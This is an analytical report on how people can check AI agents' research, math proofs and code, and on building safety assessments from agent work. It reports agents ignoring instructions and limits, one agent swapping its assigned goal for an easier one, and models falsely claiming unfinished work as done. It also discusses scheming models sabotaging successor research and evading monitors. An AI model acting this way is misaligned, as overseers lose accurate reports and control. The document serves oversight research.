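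The agents needed no other help with the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Yet 9 of the 11 study collaborators who answered had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The persona agent also produced a minor finding of interest, that training a model on only the style of a misaligned model didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

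### Where the two papers went wrong

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, gave it 2 out of 6. The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods to compare. It tried one, saw some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours. It then studied five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", with no clear reason for choosing those five, and the results didn't hold when it expanded to ten. It measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list, after training the model on text typical of that trait, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary.

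Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. Its agent tried six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed the goal and argued that no alarm of the kind requested could exist. Nguyen called this "proof by example", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal would fail. But he knew from his own work that those signals don't work, so the experimental results were correct.

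| Step | Persona paper | TabPFN paper | Human job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Gave no clear use for the answer | Replaced "build an alarm" with "show that none can exist" | Specification |
| Choice of experiments | Used arbitrary traits, small homemade datasets and a circular measure | Relied mostly on artificial changes to the data | Supervision |
| Interpretation | May have overstated its control over the traits | Treated a few failures as proof of impossibility | Verification |
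| Writing | Was dense and had almost no figures | Hid the main points among engineering details | Verification |

The persona paper failed mostly because of its choice of experiments, and the TabPFN paper mostly because of its interpretation. The last column is less certain because a more detailed assignment could have ruled out word counts from the start, so their use may be a failure of specification.

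Supervision was probably the easiest chance to save either project. A researcher who read the persona agent's log on the first evening would have seen that it had dropped two of its three methods, and could have taken a few minutes to tell it to return to them. One correction might not have been enough, because the agents gradually stopped following instructions. They ignored rules on how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues also suspect that even several more weeks would not have produced a positive result.

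### AI reviewers and a second model

The AI reviewer that the agents consulted never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same faults as the human reviewers, including Nguyen's main objection that six failed signals don't rule out a seventh. But it listed the serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Similarly, in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run and the agents adopted most of them, but the criticism never changed an agent's choice of question.

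The rejections are still encouraging for a lab with too few reviewers, because it could have discarded both papers on the AI reviewer's advice before any person opened them. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether this reviewer recognizes good work or rejects everything. A lab could test this fairly easily by giving the reviewer a mix of strong and weak papers by humans.

To check whether the model or its software had caused the first run's problems, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, which left little for properly testing the one it chose or writing the paper. It found a real dataset, an improvement on the first agent's mostly artificial ones, and honestly reported a negative result. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed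 nothing new. The study includes no score from Nguyen for this run, so the run is weaker evidence than the two reviews.

### What a thousand reviews would cost

Kirgis and colleagues don't record the reviewers' hours, but they write that grading at this depth takes an expert days. At two eight-hour days per submission, a thousand submissions would take 16,000 hours. The hypothetical 100 researchers, each reviewing for 20 hours a week, would need eight weeks, grading 125 submissions a week instead of 400. At five days per submission, they would need 20 weeks.

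At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, 16,000 hours of reading would cost $2.4 million. The two main runs each used about 40 percent of their inference budget or less, so inference for a thousand submissions would cost about $1.2 million. Reading the papers would therefore cost about twice as much as the inference used to produce them, though GPUs would add to the cost of production.

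Finding qualified reviewers may be a bigger difficulty than money. Africa and Nguyen could judge the papers well because each had spent months on the same question. A thousand different questions would need a thousand reviewers or teams with similar experience, more than the field could supply. Such reviewers don't exist for questions that no human has worked on.

Finding out why a project failed takes even longer. The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. Averaged over all five runs, including two early trials, that is at least 20 hours per run. A lab wouldn't do this for every rejected paper, but it would have to do it for some to improve its next batch.

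### How far two cases go

The two rejections show that an agent can complete all the engineering for a research project and still produce nothing worth publishing. They are weak evidence of how often agents fail, because an agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time.

Even these two verdicts are open to doubt. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, and the original authors had taken months. But the papers' faults are specific and don't look like matters of taste.

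Blind review would remove some of these doubts, but it has its own problems. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop under blind review, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Reviewers at AI conferences have little time and aren't required to check every detail, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only the acceptances. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

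### 135 papers from newer agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that included newer models and used an AI as the judge. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, each proposed one or more follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and stated what a successful paper would have to achieve. An AI turned these conditions into detailed checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts. Nine agents then each attempted all 15 follow-ups with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

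No paper passed, partly because missing a single item meant failing. 128 papers lacked some required file or record, such as a plan written before the tests. GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, satisfied 84 percent of the items about the research itself. Other failures were more serious. In 83 papers the agent missed the scientific targets, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because the paper didn't match its code.

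Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in their two papers. In the larger trial, Opus 4.8, the model they had used, claimed to have finished work it hadn't done in 9 of its 15 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in two and GPT-6 Astra in one. If newer agents really do make false claims this much less often, reviewers can spend less time checking that experiments took place and more on what the results mean.

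Astra's figure may be biased in its favor because Astra was also the judge. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on physics research, found that an Opus 5.5 reviewer was more lenient toward models from its own family.

One of the failures shows how a quick reading can miss an honest mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished, using the list of experiments from the first program, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. A person would have found the omission only by comparing the results with the original plan.

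The agents took about 14 hours per paper on average, and the AI judge took 28 minutes, compared with days for an expert. The judge could work this quickly because the scientists had written down in advance what they wanted. This moved some of the work from checking papers to writing checklists. A checklist, like a benchmark, can be reused for any number of attempts, but every new question needs its own. The conditions are also minimum requirements, so someone would still have to read a paper that passed.

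### Choosing among ideas

An expert also has to decide which questions deserve a checklist. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having ideas harder. Two of the fifteen thought the difficulty was "validation", telling good ideas from bad, rather than producing ideas. This view comes from two people interviewed in August or September 2025, before any of the models in this section existed, so it needs experimental support.

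In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six recent models read seven new papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, in sets of five that they ranked from most to least worth running. Other agents then attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results. The auditors considered 194 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

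The agents' top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favorite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent wrote down first worked about as well, so the ranking may have added nothing. No human judged the experiments, and two of the three auditors were also models being tested.

Poor ranking hardly matters when experiments are this cheap. A set of five cost about $15 to propose and run with a single agent, so a lab could run them all and look at the results. It couldn't do that with five pre-training experiments at $20 million each, so someone would have to choose among them. Kanke cites a risk assessment of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. The paper also cites Anthropic's TASTE, a study of AI safety proposals in which automated judges matched experts'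 preferences little better than chance.

Opinions about ideas that haven't been carried out can also mislead. In another study that Kanke describes, experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI's advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. A lab that chose projects from proposals alone could therefore fill its safety share with ideas that only sound original.

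### Making agents' work easier to read

Better software might reduce the hours each paper takes. In the online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, one researcher described building prototypes of an interface for reading agents' research. Each project would have a "contract" that states the hypothesis and what the agent must deliver, and a script that reruns the work with one click. The interface would also show which projects depend on the same data, so a reader who finds a flaw in a dataset can see every result it affects. The researcher hasn't yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working with agents.

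That is one person's experience with early prototypes, and a better design may well succeed. A contract would have helped with the persona paper, because a reader could have seen within a minute that the agent meant to measure traits by counting words. A replication button would have helped less with the TabPFN paper, because its experiments were right but its conclusion claimed more than they showed. The interface could display the AI reviewer's objections next to each claim, but the reviewer had already listed the flaw in that conclusion among minor complaints, so someone would still have to recognize which objection was fatal.

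## Code review under an AI mandate, and mathematics checked by machine

AI agents now write software faster than programmers can read it, and in October 2026 mathematicians received hundreds of AI-written papers in a single day. Programmers check code by reviewing each other's work and watching for anything that breaks, while a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line if someone has written it in a suitable language.

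### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

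That comparison doesn't show how much of the rise was due to AI. Comparing users of AI with non-users would be misleading too, because the early adopters had been more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with their own earlier record, which worked because people started using AI in different months. Their preferred model is

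log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β₁Aᵢₜ + β₂ log(1 + Cᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + error

where yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests by developer i in month t, αᵢ is that developer's usual level, and δₜ covers whatever affected everyone that month. A is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. C is the amount of AI-written code the developer had accumulated by the month before.

At the usage levels of April 2026, AI made a developer 1.46 times as productive. Starting to use it raised output by about 12 percent, and the rest of the gain came with accumulated use. Under a less strict model, the gain is about double after nine months. The size of the gain is uncertain because two other methods gave average effects of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

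The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most about a fifth of the gain. The developers seem to have produced more code, but He and colleagues could not measure how much that code accomplished.

They call the result an upper envelope because the company was a favorable place for AI. It was young, it didn't limit spending on AI tools, and much of its code was new. In repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12 percent, which could be due to chance. The data are private, so outsiders can't check the figures.

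The company had no difficulty spending more on AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on its main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Some of that spending replaced spending on another tool, but a rule that measured effort by inference spending would still have counted roughly a twentyfold increase.

### What the reviewers stopped reading

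More people were also writing code, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
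| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more review work in total, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests the company used to get, it now got 310. People had commented on 39 of the 100, and they commented on about 65 of the 310, or 1.7 times as many. That increase was close to the growth in the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

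So close reading grew roughly with the number of reviewers, as in the earlier calculation of review hours, but the company kept shipping code. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read all of it and found nothing to correct, but reviewers with twice the load probably didn't read every change as carefully as before.

Changes that people examined took longer to get through review. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. This figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across the whole company shrank again in 2026, but only because more changes skipped the slow review queue. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in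 the same month.

The evidence is mixed on whether this extra time goes into corrections. He et al. found that AI-written code did not go through more rounds of revision. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code.

Developers elsewhere have adapted in similar ways. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 57 percent of developers reported focusing on the most important concerns within a pull request, and 40 percent reported sorting their review queue by factors such as risk and deadlines. Only 34 percent had set aside more time for reviewing. These responses make sense when a reviewer can tell which changes are risky, but that is harder in research, where a routine-looking choice of dataset can ruin the result.

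None of this obviously lowered quality at the company He and colleagues studied. Developers reverted, or undid, a slightly smaller share of changes than before. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues regard as roughly flat. But a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once AI does most of the reviewing, and people revert only the mistakes they notice. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, more than pull requests in general, and the data don't show whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

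AI developers are reading less of their code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organizations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that had no traces of AI, the same as before coding agents existed. But they reviewed fewer of the pull requests from what the paper calls "fleet operators", contributors who apparently run many agents at once. That rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent, though it fell only to 40 percent in a fixed set of active repositories. Much of this code is probably ordinary software, but some of the organizations are the kind that a safety share would apply to.

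### Where the extra code went

He and colleagues had no release records, so they couldn't follow the code as far as the customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, could, at least for public software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, since by then many apparent non-users were using AI privately. Their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents were:

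| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, the later stages where people still do the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

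σ plays the same role in Tadepalli's model of research. For the made-up lab with 100 researchers and agents that can do 80 percent of the tasks, a σ of 0.25 gives a human ceiling of about 850 researchers' worth of output, compared with about 6,200 at Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61. The 0.25 comes from a different industry and a differently built model, so it isn't an estimate for alignment. It does show that a value well below 0.61 is plausible where people have to handle what AI produces.

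Code review comes between a pull request and a release, but it may not be the weak link. The company with the mandate got around its shortage of reviewers by letting AI approve more of the code, and other teams could do the same. Many projects on GitHub also have only one developer, who isn't waiting for anyone's approval but may be held up by deciding what to build or whether it is ready.

Some of the gap may also come from how the study counts output. A team that publishes a new version every month still makes 12 releases a year, even if each contains three times as much new code. A developer who writes more code for the same project still counts as working on one project. Commits and releases would then grow at different rates even if nothing delayed the work.

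After release, demand matters more. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply on two of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase on any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Reviewers can't have caused this, because the apps had already reached the stores. Either the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

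Review and demand probably both matter, but neither study follows a change from review to use, so we can't tell how much each contributes. A company could test this by giving extra reviewers to a random half of its teams. If those teams released more than the others, and customers used what they released, then review had been limiting their output.

Demand can also limit safety research, because a lab can use only so many verified results at a time. Suppose agents find 400 training changes that each reduce some kind of misbehavior, and people verify all of them. If the lab trains a new model every two months and can test 20 changes in each run, testing them all takes over three years. By then many of the changes will be obsolete. Extra reviewers would not speed this up, though some of the safety share could go to more test runs.

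### 722 manuscripts in a day

Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new math preprints (papers posted before peer review) that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, though part of the rise may be greater willingness to admit it. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro.

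About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November. If each family has one main result, about 156 families have a Lean version and the other 216 do not.

The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three. It revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

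It is much less clear how many of the remaining 719 manuscripts are correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had not endorsed the findings, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the group had confirmed them. Experts usually need months or years to accept a major result. Nobody seems to have published a count of the manuscripts that independent experts have checked since October.

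Infobae collected a range of first impressions of the release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics.

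If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the 216 main results that lack a Lean proof, checking them all would take one person more than eight years. The model would have produced them with about 650 hours of computing. A single specialist couldn't check them all anyway, because the results come from many branches of mathematics.

OpenAI has promised money for workshops and conferences on understanding such results, but most of the checking still falls to people it doesn't employ, who can refuse. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release of so many files at once and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The AI Futures Project's safety floor would similarly rely on outside readers.

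### What Lean leaves to people

To check a theorem in Lean, someone first writes the statement as code, including definitions of every term. Then a person or an AI supplies a proof, and the software accepts it only if each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. A reader who trusts the software needs to examine only the statement and the definitions, so the human work of checking doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

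AI has also made it easy to put proofs in this form. Mint reported that in September OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours writing and verifying the formal proof. If that holds for other results, OpenAI could use computing power instead of experts' time for much of the remaining 58 percent.

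But someone has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean's type for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 3 − 5 equals 0 because the type has no negative numbers. Lean can therefore prove that subtracting one natural number from another never gives less than 0. This is false for ordinary subtraction, so a reader who doesn't know the convention will draw the wrong conclusion from a correct proof.

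The Navier–Stokes release had a related problem. Four weeks after it, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge published its finding that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore probably does not invalidate the result, but anyone who read the paper to learn why the theorem was true was studying an argument that Lean had not checked.

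Lean divides the work this way on the leaderboard it runs for AI systems. Software verifies the solutions automatically, but each new problem goes through a careful review before it joins the benchmark.

A proof checker also can't determine whether a result is new. In August OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The experts spent a few days reading a paper of nearly 250 pages to find this out, and a Lean proof would not have helped.

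Lean also doesn't measure a theorem's importance or make its proof easier to understand. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favorite problems. If Lean had verified the theorem in such a manuscript, mathematicians could still absorb it by trusting it, citing it and building on it without understanding the proof. But they would have trouble adapting the method to a related problem, which is often why a proof interests them.

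### Which alignment work resembles code, and which resembles proofs

Much of what safety researchers build is ordinary software, such as monitors, test environments and the programs that run experiments. The example of the company with the mandate suggests that a lab could let agents write far more of this code without its staff reading all of it.

The comparison is weaker for code that produces research results. Customers complain when a payment page stops working, and someone reverts the change, but a scoring script that counts a dishonest answer as honest produces a slightly better number, which draws no complaint. A low revert rate would therefore be less informative for a safety team than for a software company. A lab could partly compensate by planting known errors in its research code and counting how many the AI reviewers catch.

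Theorems are only a small part of alignment research. Researchers can prove that a small program never grants an agent access to certain files, or that a method of supervision works under stated assumptions. Agents could produce thousands of such proofs, and Lean could check them all, but people would still have to check whether the assumptions describe a real system. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a monitor catches 95 percent of sabotage, provided that the monitored model has no information about how the monitor works. Lean could confirm the theorem, but someone would have to find out whether the model has that information.

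Anthropic's studies of automated alignment researchers fall between code review and machine-checked mathematics. As with Lean, people check the test once, however many attempts follow. But Lean rejects an invalid proof however often an agent tries, whereas people still have to inspect a benchmark's highest-scoring attempts in case they exploited its flaws.

The rejected paper on personas had neither kind of check. Its five traits were poorly chosen, but Lean could not have detected that, and no product would have broken if a lab had believed the result.

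## Whether people can judge a safety assessment built from agents' work

A lab that wrongly believed the persona paper would probably lose little. Releasing a new model is a bigger decision, because it depends on hundreds of results and the lab may not get a chance to correct a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that agents' research could make labs worse at this decision, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

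### One decision from thousands of papers

The plan they examine is common among AI companies. A lab starts with agents it has confirmed are not scheming, meaning they don't covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. People and agents then work out how to align the next, more capable model. Once released, that model joins the research on its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time.

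Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues use the term broadly to cover a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgment. The estimate has to be calibrated. If a lab gives each of a hundred models a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming. The lab uses all the papers the agents write in a round, possibly thousands, to make one decision.

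A mistake in one round can also affect later rounds, because a scheming model that passes could sabotage the research on its successors. If each assessment has a 5 percent chance of passing a scheming model, and these mistakes are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about a lab that believes its research has succeeded when it has failed. They set aside sabotage and the case in which the lab knows the research has failed.

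### Evidence that comes only from proxies

A lab has to use proxies to assess whether a very capable model is safe, because it can't give the model a chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. These proxies include honesty tests, experiments on models that researchers have trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what each result implies about the model the lab wants to release.

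Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, but nearly everyone can tell whether a photo contains one, so they can train and check a model that does the same. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers doesn't help much with these tasks, because the new reviewers tend to be wrong in the same direction. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, so a larger panel of them would have reached the same conclusion. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

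Physics recovered from wrong ideas because they eventually conflicted with experiments. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, an overconfident assessment might be exposed only when a dangerous model is released.

Much of the argument depends on this premise, which is weaker for current models than for future ones. Labs have released models with serious faults, noticed the faults and trained better models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but expect it to become harder to catch as models become more capable.

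They also expect agents to take over more of the judgment. Even an agent with a clearly defined task already makes many small decisions. An agent that tries to provoke bad behavior, for example, has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. Later, agents would propose their own measures and write the assessments, and people would be more like a foundation reading reports from the projects it funds. An agent could then introduce a flaw into a measure like the performance gap recovered, and the flaw would affect every study that tried to improve its score on that measure.

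### Why agents' errors are harder to find

Human researchers make mistakes too, so Bowkis and colleagues need to explain why agents' mistakes would be harder to catch. They give five reasons.

Much of the difficulty in judging agents' work comes from training them for human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a batch of agents' papers contains 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90 percent of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10 percent of the time. If training removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, the next batch will contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 50 errors in the first batch and only 9 in the second, so the agents seem more than five times as reliable. But the number of errors that reviewers miss falls only from 50 to 41.

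Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A lab can easily fix this once someone notices it. Subtler leaks are harder to fix. Models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from small clues, so the style of a test written by an agent could reveal that it is a test.

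Human research teams differ in training, habits and favorite theories, so one team often catches what another missed. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so if one copy misreads a certain kind of result, most of the others probably will too.

The volume of agents' work also makes an assessment harder to judge. Reviewers with more to read are under pressure to read quickly, and an assessment that cites more papers has more possible connections between them. Ten papers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Checking every pair still wouldn't be enough, because a group of papers can depend on each other in a way that doesn't show up in any two of them.

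Finally, solutions for systems much smarter than people may rely on arguments that people can't follow. This is the most speculative of the five reasons and matters least for the models that a safety share would pay for now. The other four could apply to current agents, which already sometimes oversell unfinished work.

All of this is consistent with the agents' success against ten known failures. Chen and colleagues cite the argument when they warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

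### Ten tests with one blind spot

A lab can reach a wrong conclusion even if every paper it uses is correct. Suppose it runs ten tests on a model, and each test has a 20 percent chance of missing a certain fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If whatever makes one test miss the fault makes the others miss it too, the chance is 20 percent, the same as with a single test.

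Real tests would be somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that the fault lies in a blind spot that all the tests share, and m the chance that a single test misses a fault outside it. The chance that n tests all miss the fault is then

P(all miss) = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

If c is 1 percent and each test still misses 20 percent of the time overall, m is about 19 percent. The results are:

| Number of tests | Independent tests | Shared blind spot of 1 percent | All misses shared |
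|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.00% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 1.00% | 20% |

If the tests share a blind spot of only 1 percent, those after the fifth add almost nothing. A lab that assumes the tests are independent won't notice, because its estimate keeps improving with every test.

Suppose the lab initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is scheming, and will release it once that chance is below one in a million. If honest models always pass, a lab that treats the tests as independent will release the model after it passes eight. With the 1 percent blind spot, the real chance that the model is scheming is then about one in 900.

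More agent labor can therefore raise a lab's confidence faster than its knowledge. This is worse than diminishing returns because the lab could release a model it would otherwise have held back, rather than just waste compute on tests that teach it nothing.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong. Shared errors can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

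Safety engineers have tools for this problem, including diagrams called Bayesian belief networks that map which pieces of evidence depend on which. These tools help with connections someone has thought of. A lab could also ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

In an online discussion of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, one commenter drew a comparison to the pricing of complex credit products before 2008. Analysts had estimated how defaults were correlated using data from years in which house prices only rose. Their models were reasonable for those years, but the combined result was catastrophically wrong when prices fell. The commenter doubted that better methods of combining the evidence would have caught the error, since all the evidence came from the same period.

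### Whether readers would simply trust agents less

Another commenter thought the paper overstates the danger of overconfidence, because people who know that some of the agents' work is bad, but not which parts, will give all of it less weight. On this view, millions of papers by agents might change people's minds only as much as thousands of papers by humans would, and the main harm would be lost productivity.

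This objection is a good one, and it describes an ordinary limit on how much labor the research can absorb. Whether it removes the danger depends on how readers discount the papers. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tests and cautiously counts them as ten. If it treats those ten as independent, it still puts the chance of missing the fault at one in ten million, although the real chance is 1 percent. A fixed discount only means that it takes more tests to make the lab overconfident. To avoid overconfidence, the lab would need to limit how much any number of similar tests can persuade it, and to set that limit it needs some idea of how large the tests' shared blind spot is.

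Skeptical readers also fall back on what they believed before. Their caution protects a lab from bad evidence, but it also means the lab wastes good evidence it has paid for. An executive who already thought the model was safe, for example, could dismiss worrying results from agents as easily as reassuring ones.

### Judging the researcher as well as the research

A reader can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its contents or by asking who wrote it and how. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. People normally use both. For example, a scientist who reads a colleague's paper rarely repeats the experiments, partly because she has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get them right.

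For agents, evaluating the process would mean studying how a model behaves on work that people can check, examining its internal activity, and working out whether it will behave the same way on work they can't check. This could let safety research absorb much more agent labor, because a lab would evaluate each model once instead of evaluating every paper. If a lab spent 10,000 hours establishing that a model does honest and competent research, and the model then wrote 100,000 papers, the evaluation would take six minutes per paper, compared with five hours for the hypothetical reviewers earlier.

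However, every paper would then depend on the same judgment about the model, so a mistake in that judgment could affect all 100,000. The lab would still need to check some papers closely, preferably in areas where the model had no information suggesting that anyone could check.

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, partly because his goal is nearer. He wants to safely reach AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, then use it to solve the harder problems. Anyone who believes that humans could eventually solve alignment alone must already believe that humans can recognize good alignment research. Carlsmith notes that this argument covers only research by humans, whose motives are easier to judge.

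He also points out that alignment researchers share many of these problems with everyone else. Companies that want agents to find drugs or design products have to evaluate the agents' work too, so solving these problems is worth a lot of money. The same problems could slow capabilities research. But a bad product design does less damage than a bad safety assessment, and the solutions might arrive only after AI has begun to advance very quickly.

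Some alignment work is harder to evaluate than ordinary science. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging research they can test with experiments or formal proofs, which he thinks includes much of alignment research. He thinks their record is weaker in what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the future, where they can only think and argue. In comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a critic replied that normal science also requires conceptual work. Carlsmith answered that other sciences manage it reasonably well, but this leaves open how well people can judge alignment research that no experiment can test.

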